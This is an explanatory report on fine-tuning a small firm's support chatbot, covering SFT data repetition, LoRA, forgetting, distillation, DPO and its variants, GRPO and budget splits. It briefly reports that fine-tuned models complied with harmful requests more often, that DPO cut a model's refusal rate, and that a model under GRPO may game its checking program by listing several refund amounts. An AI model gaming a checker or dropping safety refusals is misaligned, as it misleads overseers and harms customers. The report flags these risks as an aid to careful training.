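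When the training answers include long written-out reasoning, repeating a small set of examples can work better than training once on a larger set, contrary to the usual advice in machine learning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Olmo3-7B both ways, with the same number of weight updates. One pass (epoch) over 51,200 examples gave an average score of 17% on hard maths and science questions, while 32 epochs over 1,600 examples gave 39%.

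Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. An instruction-tuned chatbot can already end a short reply, so the firm should expect a much smaller improvement.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with the Qwen3-14B base model. On one set of competition maths problems, the model scored 61.7% after eight passes over 2,500 examples and 48.0% after one pass over 20,000. It scored 66.0% after eight passes over all 20,000, with the same number of updates as in the other two runs but eight times as many examples in each update. Repeating examples was therefore a good use of limited compute, but new examples still helped.

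The two teams got different results from training on bad examples. Kopiczko and colleagues found that reasoning that ended in a wrong answer trained Olmo3-7B about as well as correct reasoning, and sometimes better. They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which may be useful practice. But when Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on low-quality maths solutions, the model's coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. The wrong answers in the first experiment were long attempts by a capable model, so the results may not conflict. Neither result justifies leaving a factual error, such as a wrong returns period, in a support reply used for training.

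Repetition seems to matter less for imitating a writing style. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhang, Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write paper titles in the style of particular authors. They compared small sets with many passes against larger sets with few, keeping examples times passes constant, and saw no difference. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the firm's problem, but it scored titles by their word overlap with the real ones, which is a crude test of style.

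Example length also matters a little. In *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of at most 1 billion parameters on a gender-bias detection task, using training sets with the same total number of tokens. About 455 short examples gave 29.4% accuracy, and 171 longer ones gave 27.8%. This difference is too small to justify choosing examples by length.

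The firm already has its 300 replies, so it mainly has to decide how many passes to make over them. At the $0.44 rate, ten passes cost 66 cents. It can afford to try three, five and ten passes and compare the results on questions it kept out of training.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning

LoRA should be enough for a dataset this small. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in every case. The two learned equally well on small and medium datasets. LoRA fell behind only when the data held more information than its added weights could store.

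By a rough calculation, the firm is far from that limit. The lab estimates that memorising training text takes about one bit per token, and that a network can store about two bits per weight. The firm's 300 examples contain 150,000 tokens, so memorising them would take roughly 150,000 bits. LoRA's size depends on its rank, the width of the thin matrices it adds. Even at rank 1, LoRA adds about 3 million weights to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which can store about 6 million bits, or 40 times what the firm needs.

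LoRA also needs less computation. For a matrix with *N* rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token. LoRA at rank *R* takes 2N² + 6NR, because it never calculates an update for the large matrix. With N = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

These results depend on a few settings that are easy to get wrong:

- LoRA should cover all the model's layers. Many older recipes add it only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and this did clearly worse even with the same number of trained weights.
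- The best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times for runs under about 100 updates. The firm's run would be this short, since 300 examples in batches of 32 make about ten updates per pass.
- Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original, gives instructions for reproducing the results with free software.

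The lab measured loss, which may not track the quality of replies. Other comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) states its finding in its title, but the experiments used about 100,000 examples of programming and maths. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weights in very different ways, so two models with the same score on the firm's test could behave differently elsewhere. Neither finding is a strong reason for a small firm to pay for full fine-tuning.

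### Overfitting and forgetting

A model overfits when it learns the training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones. The standard warning sign is rising loss on held-out examples, but this can mislead in SFT. Kopiczko and colleagues found that held-out loss rose while scores on their tests improved. Zhou and colleagues also found that held-out loss did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they used 50 held-out prompts to choose by hand among versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes over the training data.

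Kopiczko and colleagues suggest watching the share of training tokens that the model predicts correctly. Gains stopped once this share approached 100%, and further training could hurt performance. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. To make Qwen3-14B clearly overfit, Ren and colleagues had to train it for 16 passes at double their normal learning rate, without lowering the rate during training. Its scores then fell across most tests, including maths, and its answers grew longer again.

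Ren and colleagues found that general abilities often dropped in the first pass and recovered later. Stopping very early can therefore miss the recovery, and a single early test can make a run look worse than it is. Their experiments used base models and long reasoning, so a short run on an instruction-tuned chatbot may not show this drop.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the training data doesn't exercise. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines Lab trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. When chat examples made up 30% of the data, instruction following fell only to 79%, and the company score reached 36%. The answers in those chat examples were generated by Qwen3-8B itself, and they preserved its abilities better than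 answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still forgot.

SFT can degrade a model even when the training data is the model's own answers. When the lab ran SFT on Qwen3-32B with answers that the same model had just written, the model got worse at following instructions. Each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample of what the model would say, and the small errors add up.

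Repeating a small set does not seem to make forgetting worse. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B lost less on a broad test of knowledge after repeated passes over 200 examples than after the same number of updates on fresh ones. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. After Ren and colleagues trained models on maths reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request was educational. Safety fell much less when the training answers left out the long reasoning, as support replies do.

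A run of 30 to 100 updates should disturb the firm's chatbot far less than training on a company's documents would. The firm should still test it on tasks the 300 replies don't cover, such as refusing an abusive request or answering in the format a customer asks for.

### Demonstrations from a stronger model

If 300 replies are too few, the firm can cheaply generate more with a stronger model (the teacher). Training on them is ordinary SFT, and the model in training (the student) copies the teacher's faults along with its strengths. The student may learn the teacher's confident tone without its accuracy, and it can pick up other traits.

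The teacher's quality also determines whether more data helps. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions from two Qwen3 models and measured how often at least one of several attempts was right. Quadrupling the training budget raised the best score from 55.0% to 66.6% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5% with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher.

Another weakness is that the student only ever sees the teacher's answers. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in a situation its training did not cover. On-policy distillation addresses this by training on the student's own answers:

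1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token receives a reward of log p(teacher) − log p(student).
4. Training makes tokens with higher rewards more likely, and the student writes new answers.

Suppose the student writes "Thirty days, hun" even though the prompt contains the 14-day policy. If the student gave "Thirty" a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward for that token is log(0.05 ÷ 0.50), or −2.30. If both gave "days" a probability of 0.98, its reward is zero. The penalty falls on the token where the answer went wrong, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole reply a single score.

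On-policy distillation reportedly saves a lot of compute. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the Qwen team used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 55.0% to 67.6% on competition maths. On-policy distillation from the same starting score reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The lab's own version went from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would take 9 to 30 times as much compute, where the higher figure includes the compute the teacher needs to write the SFT data. Both figures rely on extrapolating the SFT results from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

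Large developers have taken up on-policy distillation. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialist teachers. But 1,800 GPU hours would cost $3,150 at $1.75 an hour, over three times the firm's budget. In the online discussion of *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the research team says each example takes far more compute than in SFT because the student must first write an answer. The team got its best results by running SFT and then on-policy distillation. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which usually means using an open-weight teacher.

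Distillation may be most useful to a small firm for restoring instruction following lost during fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab took the model it had trained on 70% company documents and 30% chat, then trained it further on general chat prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Instruction following rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%, and the score on company knowledge rose from 36% to 41%. A small firm could also use its own starting model as the teacher, without paying for a stronger one.

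Contracts may limit the choice of teacher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. A kettle shop's support chatbot is unlikely to count as a competing model, but the wording differs between providers and changes over time. An open-weight teacher with a permissive licence is simpler. Qwen3, for example, uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause against training other models on the model's answers.

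## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

If SFT on the appliance firm's 300 replies isn't enough, the firm can then train the chatbot on preference pairs with DPO. Following the DPO formula step by step helps explain what the method needs from its data and why it can make the chosen replies themselves less likely, which is its best-known failure.

### From comparisons to a formula

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice that also underlies chess ratings. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number r(x, y), called its reward. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

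P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The aim, as in RLHF, is a model that writes high-reward answers without moving too far from the reference model. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and q(y | x) the probability from the reference model. Training should maximise the average, over the answers the model writes, of

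r(x, y) − β × log[p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x)]

The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more, so β sets how strongly the model is penalised for differing from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model is

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reward, and the constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β allows a much bigger change from the reference model. If the reference model finds two replies equally likely and one has a reward 1 higher than the other, the best model makes that reply 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

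Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so calculating it is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log[p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The two answers in a pair have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), which cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Only probabilities that the two models can calculate remain. Let Δ(y) = log p(y | x) − log q(y | x), which is how much an answer's log-probability has changed since training began. The loss for one pair is then

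L = −log σ(β × [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)])

The change in an answer's log-probability takes the place of a reward model's score.

The derivation assumes that all the comparisons reflect one consistent ranking. OpenAI accordingly advises that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should also beat C. If one of the firm's support agents likes brief replies and another likes chatty ones, their preference pairs will partly cancel each other out.

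### A worked example

The log-probability of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it is usually a large negative number. Suppose it starts at −40 for the chosen reply and −42 for the rejected one, with β = 0.1. The table shows two ways training could go.

| | Chosen | Rejected | β × [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)] | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
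| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −38 | −47 | 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Both fall | −43 | −55 | 0.1 × (−3 + 13) = 1.0 | 0.313 |

The loss is lower when both replies become less likely, even though the chosen reply then has only a twentieth of its original probability (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The rejected reply's probability has fallen further, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

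Training pushes hardest on pairs the model still ranks wrongly, with strength β × σ(−m), where *m* is the number in the fourth column. σ(−m) starts at 0.50 for every pair and drops to 0.33 in the middle row and 0.27 in the last. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

In the same expression, a large β stops the model early in training, close to where it began, because the push on each pair fades sooner. With β = 0.1, the push shrinks to a fifth of its starting strength once Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) reaches 22. With β = 0.01, the difference has to reach 220.

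### Why chosen answers can lose probability

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other answers, and this shift may be harmless if they mean the same thing as the chosen one.

Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers to see which words gain probability when the preferred answer loses it. When they trained OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

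Razin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two answers. The model represents "No" and "Never" in much the same way internally, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers that of "No". The rest of the update raises the probability of whatever is least like "Never", which can be "Yes". The same thing happened with full-length answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

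The derivation also has a gap, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is supposed to cover every possible answer, but the data contain only two per prompt. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that a penalty covering only those two answers gives the same loss. Under mild conditions, the best model under this narrower penalty gives each of the two answers at most 37% of its original probability. Their modified loss, SquaredPO, raises β for an answer as its probability falls. It performed about as well as DPO in training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts.

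*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a very small model, the lost probability moved to outputs the model was already confident about. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in probability on test prompts, so it is not limited to the training pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO has tended to weaken maths and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. A chatbot can lose some of the hundreds of acceptable ways to explain a returns policy and still explain it well, but a partial refund has only one correct figure.

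The usual remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, so that training also directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues found that this helped less than removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations in the model.

Yuan (2026, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*) used the SFT term on a dataset close in size to the firm's. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages over tokens. The likelihood of the chosen answers barely changed, and more than 96% of the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. Even so, accuracy fell by 30 points on one of three test tasks, sorting queries into five categories. It fell by 3.5 points on writing structured commands and hardly at all on extracting details from text. These figures are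 averages over eight runs.

Most of the chosen answers in that dataset were about 200 words long, while the sorting task requires only a label. This mismatch may explain the damage, but Yuan did not test it and did not run a version without the SFT term. The same damage is a risk for the firm if its chatbot also labels each chat for the right department. Adding a few dozen pairs with a short label as the chosen answer would be an easy precaution.

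Training software commonly logs the log-probability of the chosen answers relative to the reference model. If this value drops steadily, the firm should read some new replies from the model being trained before taking the falling loss as a sign of improvement.

### What makes a pair informative

A preference pair is useful when one answer is clearly better. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that one training step changes an answer's log-probability roughly in proportion to how often the answer actually wins minus how often the current model implies it should. Before training, the model implies a 50% win rate for both answers in every pair. A pair on which the support staff would split evenly therefore gives no training signal on average, and a single vote on it is mostly noise.

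The two answers should also differ mainly in the quality that matters. In Yuan's style pairs, the rejected answers were half as long as the chosen ones and had lost their numbers and dates, so the pairs did not separate accuracy from detail or length. Nearly identical pairs cause the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe. Two complete drafts of a reply, one of which gets the policy wrong, make a better pair than a draft and a copy with one word changed.

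Rejected answers written by real people may be more useful than model-written ones. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write book reviews in a particular user's style. DPO gave a word-overlap score of 0.360 when the rejected answers were other users' real reviews, and 0.332 when they were model-written. The advantage didn't fully extend to CoPE, another method in the same comparison, which did better with model-written reviews on two of three measures.

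The strongest argument for on-policy pairs is that training on other pairs can reduce the loss without changing what customers see. Suppose the chatbot would never write the rejected reply, which has a log-probability of −300. Training can lower this to −350 while the chosen reply's probability stays the same. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007, but customers would notice no difference. They would see a change if training lowered the probability of a reply that the chatbot often writes.

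*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes a simple way to build preference pairs that are close to on-policy. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed the pair. A better reward model gave much better results. The firm could do the same with questions from its log and have a support agent choose the best and worst drafts, although reading five drafts takes longer than reading two.

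Software can also choose which pairs to label, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its two best selection methods reached their top scores with far fewer pairs than the alternatives. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that random selection is hard to beat for online DPO with modern models. With a few hundred questions, picking at random within each topic is probably good enough.

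### Collecting pairs all at once or in rounds

Offline DPO collects all the preference pairs before training. Online DPO works in rounds. In each round, the current model writes answers, a judge compares them, and the model trains on the new pairs. This keeps the data on-policy as the model changes.

Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of online and offline DPO at very small budgets. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, they used DPO to improve Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein shapes. They counted the budget in scored samples and measured how closely the predictions matched a known structure, where 1 is a perfect match. Online and offline DPO scored about the same at 100 samples but differed clearly at 500. At 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Keeping only the best tenth of the untrained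 model's samples gave about 0.60.

This result may not carry over to text. The main test covered a single protein, which is like training a chatbot on one question, whereas the firm needs replies that work for hundreds of questions. Boltz-2 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, and DPO can only approximate its probabilities. The scoring was automatic and exact, unlike a support agent's opinion. Kalisz and colleagues also reset the reference model at the start of each online round, which let the online version move further from the original model and could by itself explain some of the gap.

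A firm collecting 300 comparisons could split them into two rounds of 150 with little extra computation. The main drawback is that the support agents have to wait for the first training run before they judge the second batch. The protein result gives no strong reason to split a dataset this small.

### Choosing the learning rate and β

Poor settings can leave a DPO model worse than the SFT model it started from. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3 base models of five sizes through SFT, then ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs with many combinations of learning rate and β. They rated the results in Elo points, the scale used in chess. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination was 295 points above the worst, which means it would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. The best DPO model was only 176 points above the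 SFT model, and the worst ones were below it.

Choosing settings by the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked badly. On a scale where 0 is the best available combination of settings and 1 the worst, the lowest-loss run averaged 0.62 on chat tests, and for the smallest model it was the worst of all. A possible reason, shown in the worked example, is that the loss can fall while the chosen answers become less likely. Losses at different values of β are also not comparable. Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the quality of the model's answers on several tests.

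Reusing settings from another model or dataset was also risky. The best combination for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of nine for the 4-billion one. On another dataset of 60,000 pairs, the settings chosen on the first dataset were the worst of the nine for both the 8-billion and 14-billion models. Each combination had only one training run, so chance may have exaggerated some of these reversals.

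Published values of β vary widely. OpenAI's guide describes 1 as a sensible starting point but uses 0.1 in its customer-service example, which trains on 400 pairs for two epochs. Mahadik and colleagues got the best overall results on their main dataset with 0.01, the lowest value they tried. Versions of DPO that average over tokens use a different scale for β, so their values don't carry over to standard DPO.

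Searching for good settings is cheap with a small dataset. Nine runs of the 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 pairs took 169 hours of computing on H100s, a high-end graphics card, or about 3,200 pairs an hour. At $3 an hour, three passes over 300 pairs at nine settings would cost the firm roughly $8, excluding setup time. The firm could try each of three learning rates with β at 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and extend either range if the best result falls at its edge.

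For large runs, the study found that rankings after 20 to 30% of training were useful for predicting the final order, so a team can drop the weakest candidates early. The firm's runs would last only a few minutes each, so it might as well finish them all.

### Memory and computing compared with SFT

For each example, SFT runs the model forward over one answer, then backward to work out the changes to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so if a forward pass takes 1 unit, the two together take about 3. DPO does this for two answers, which takes about 6 units, and also runs the reference model forward over both, which takes 2 more. With answers of equal length, a DPO pair therefore takes about 2.7 times as much computation as an SFT demonstration.

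The reference model never changes, so software can calculate its log-probabilities once and save them. Over three passes through the data, this lowers the average compute per pass from 8 units to 6.7. It also frees the memory needed for a second copy of the model, which is about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at the usual two bytes per weight.

LoRA mostly removes the memory problem of keeping a separate reference model, because switching off the added weights turns the model in training back into the original. If the firm runs SFT first, the reference should be the model after SFT. Yuan kept a frozen copy of the LoRA weights from SFT for this purpose, which added only 1.6 million parameters to a model with 4.7 billion.

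### KTO for single ratings

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO. The most useful ones for a small organisation remove a practical obstacle, and the most common obstacle is a lack of preference pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that only needs each answer to be labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose work on how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula.

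With Δ(y) as before, the losses are

good answer: λ₁ × [1 − σ(β × (Δ(y) − z))]

bad answer: λ₂ × [1 − σ(β × (z − Δ(y)))]

Here *z*, an estimate of how far the whole model has moved from the reference, is the baseline for judging each answer. A team can use the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to give the scarcer kind of mark more influence.

If the chosen reply from the worked example counts as a good answer, with β = 0.1, λ₁ = 1 and *z* fixed at 0, its loss starts at 0.50. The loss falls to 0.45 if the reply's log-probability rises from −40 to −38, and rises to 0.57 if the log-probability drops to −43. Unlike in DPO, a large fall in a rejected reply's log-probability can't offset this increase.

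Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs into separate good and bad answers and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good answers. It suits the firm's log, in which a customer might mark a reply as unhelpful without anyone writing a better one. But customers rate replies much less carefully than annotators compare answers, so results from split pairs may overstate how well KTO works with real ratings.

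### ORPO and SimPO, which need no reference model

ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model to save memory and compute. Both use an answer's average log-probability per token, so a long answer does not score lower just because it has more tokens.

ORPO also merges SFT and preference training into one run. Let g = exp(a(y)), the model's typical probability for one token of the answer, and let the odds be g ÷ (1 − g). The loss is

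L = −a(chosen) − λ × log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

The first part is SFT on the chosen answer, so that answer must be good enough to imitate. The second penalises the model for giving the rejected answer too high a probability. If *g* is 0.50 for the chosen answer and 0.25 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and ⅓, and the loss is 0.69 + 0.29λ. According to *ORPO* (2024), using odds rather than plain probabilities keeps the penalty mild. A harsher penalty would suppress the rejected answers too much in a model still learning the task.

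SimPO has no SFT part:

L = −log σ(β × [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] − γ)

The extra term γ is a target margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. Meng and colleagues designed SimPO after noticing that models trained with DPO gave the chosen answer the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. This happens because DPO rewards a change from the reference model rather than a high probability. When applied to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral instruction-tuned model, SimPO won 32.1% of comparisons in a chat test, compared with 26.8% for DPO and 24.5% for both KTO and ORPO. These figures are corrected for judges' preference for long answers.

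A later comparison casts doubt on how general such gains are. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned model on school maths with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and SimPO was much worse, at 38.2%.

The result for SimPO is probably unfair. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, but Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The difference in average log-probability must equal γ ÷ β to reach the target margin. With Li's settings that is 5, so a typical token of the chosen answer would have to be 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer, compared with only 1.3 times at β = 2. Yet with Li's settings, SimPO came first among five methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, partly because it formatted its answers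 more reliably.

The study could also have missed modest improvements. ORPO scored 4 points more than DPO, but DPO's score varied by more than 2 points between runs, and Li's 19 comparisons required a strict significance test. Still, the book-review researchers tried KTO, ORPO and two other variants in preliminary experiments and found none consistently better than DPO. A small team should start with ordinary DPO and switch only for a practical reason, such as having ratings instead of pairs.

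### GRPO, when a program can check the answer

For some tasks, nobody needs to compare answers at all. A program can check whether a refund comes to the right amount, whether code passes its tests, or whether a label is one of the five allowed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the form of reinforcement learning that GEPA competed against, trains on such checks directly:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt.
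2. The program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and the model moves on to the next prompt with its new weights.

If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer's advantage is +1.73, and each wrong one's is −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

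GRPO needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If the model gets refunds right on 2% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of four attempts contain a right answer. At 50%, about 88% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. OpenAI similarly does not recommend its reinforcement fine-tuning service for tasks where the model has no initial skill.

Li compared the methods on the same maths problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% before training, 49.1% after DPO, 54.4% after SFT and 58.0% after GRPO with groups of four. GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and needed two graphics cards instead of one. GRPO did slightly worse than SFT and DPO on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. On a harder set of maths problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had not trained on, all the methods scored within about half a point of one another.

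The algorithm's details also mattered more here than among the DPO variants. Two close relatives of GRPO, which adjust whole answers instead of individual tokens, scored 39.6% and 5.2%. A small team should use a well-tested implementation and check early that scores are rising.

These runs used 7,473 training problems, so they are weak evidence of what GRPO can do with a few hundred prompts. GRPO can get more training out of a small prompt set than SFT can, because the model writes new answers on every pass. This also gives the model more chances to learn the quirks of those prompts or of the checking program. For example, if the program accepts any reply that contains the correct refund amount, the model may learn to list several amounts.

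The firm can also use a checking program without reinforcement learning. It could have the chatbot write several answers to each refund question, use the program to mark a correct one as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, and run DPO on the pairs. Li also built the maths pairs from the model's own answers, and DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 75.8% to 83.9%. For tone, the firm still needs people or an AI judge to compare the answers.

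## Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

A firm that plans to use both SFT and DPO has to divide its annotation budget between writing example replies for SFT and comparing drafts for DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues ran the most direct test of how to divide it. They fixed the total number of training examples, used some for SFT and the rest for DPO, and measured how well the resulting model did its task.

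### What over 1,000 training runs found

The main experiments started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and covered four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering questions helpfully, following precise instructions, and school maths. GPT-4o judged the first two by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, and automatic checks scored the other two. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% went to SFT. A comparison counted as one example, the same as a demonstration.

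Below 1,000 examples, pure SFT did best. As the budget grew, giving more of it to comparisons worked better. On the three tasks other than instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT. The larger set had 13,750 more demonstrations but only 1,250 more comparisons, so the extra demonstrations added almost nothing. On maths, though, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO.

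SFT's lead at small budgets may partly reflect the training settings. Every run used two passes over the data, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. With 500 comparisons in batches of 16, DPO makes only about 63 small updates, which may be too few to change the model much. If a team tuned DPO separately for small datasets, comparisons might start to help below 1,000 examples.

### The cold-start problem

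Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually got better at summaries and instruction following, but made only modest progress on maths. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT first largely fixed this cold-start problem, raising maths performance by 15 to 20%.

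One of their test questions shows what went wrong. A pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels, one priced at $33 and the other at twice that, so the boots cost $104. Llama 3.1 8B gave these answers:

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "The boots cost $200", with no working |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat the same wrong line |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
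| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 |

The team read 50 answers from each model and found the same pattern. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase. The model trained with DPO alone showed some working but did not learn the required layout.

Their explanation is that DPO penalises the model for moving away from its reference, and a base model that answers immediately is a poor reference for learning to work through problems carefully. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly.

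The DPO loss provides another possible reason. Suppose the base model assigns the short answer, "$200", a log-probability of −5, and assigns two worked solutions −60 and −62. A preference pair made from the two worked solutions does not include the short answer. With β = 0.1, training can cut the loss from 0.693 to 0.313 by lowering the worked solutions to −63 and −75, and the model will still output "$200". SFT on a worked solution directly raises its probability.

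The experiment may exaggerate the problem for maths. The answers in the maths pairs came from a Llama model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so they were close to on-policy for the model that went through SFT first, but off-policy for the base model.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested the same remedy on general chat. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on between 1% and 100% of a set of 207,865 demonstrations, then ran several kinds of preference training. With 5 to 10% of the demonstrations, which is still more than 10,000 examples, the models reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full set. The result supports doing some SFT first, but it doesn't show that a few dozen demonstrations are enough.

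ORPO, which merges SFT and preference learning into one stage, did better in a chat test when the two were separated. In its original form, it won 14.8% of comparisons. With a separate SFT stage first and only ORPO's preference term afterwards, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO.

### When demonstrations cost more than comparisons

Counting examples assumes that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated their results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, including the ratio of roughly 2:1 that they had paid when using GPT-4o.

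The ratio changes how much data each split buys. Take a budget of $10:

| Price of a demonstration and a comparison | All on SFT | 25% on SFT |
|---|---|---|
| $0.005 and $0.001 (5:1) | 2,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations, 7,500 comparisons |
| $0.001 and $0.005 (1:5) | 10,000 demonstrations | 2,500 demonstrations, 1,500 comparisons |

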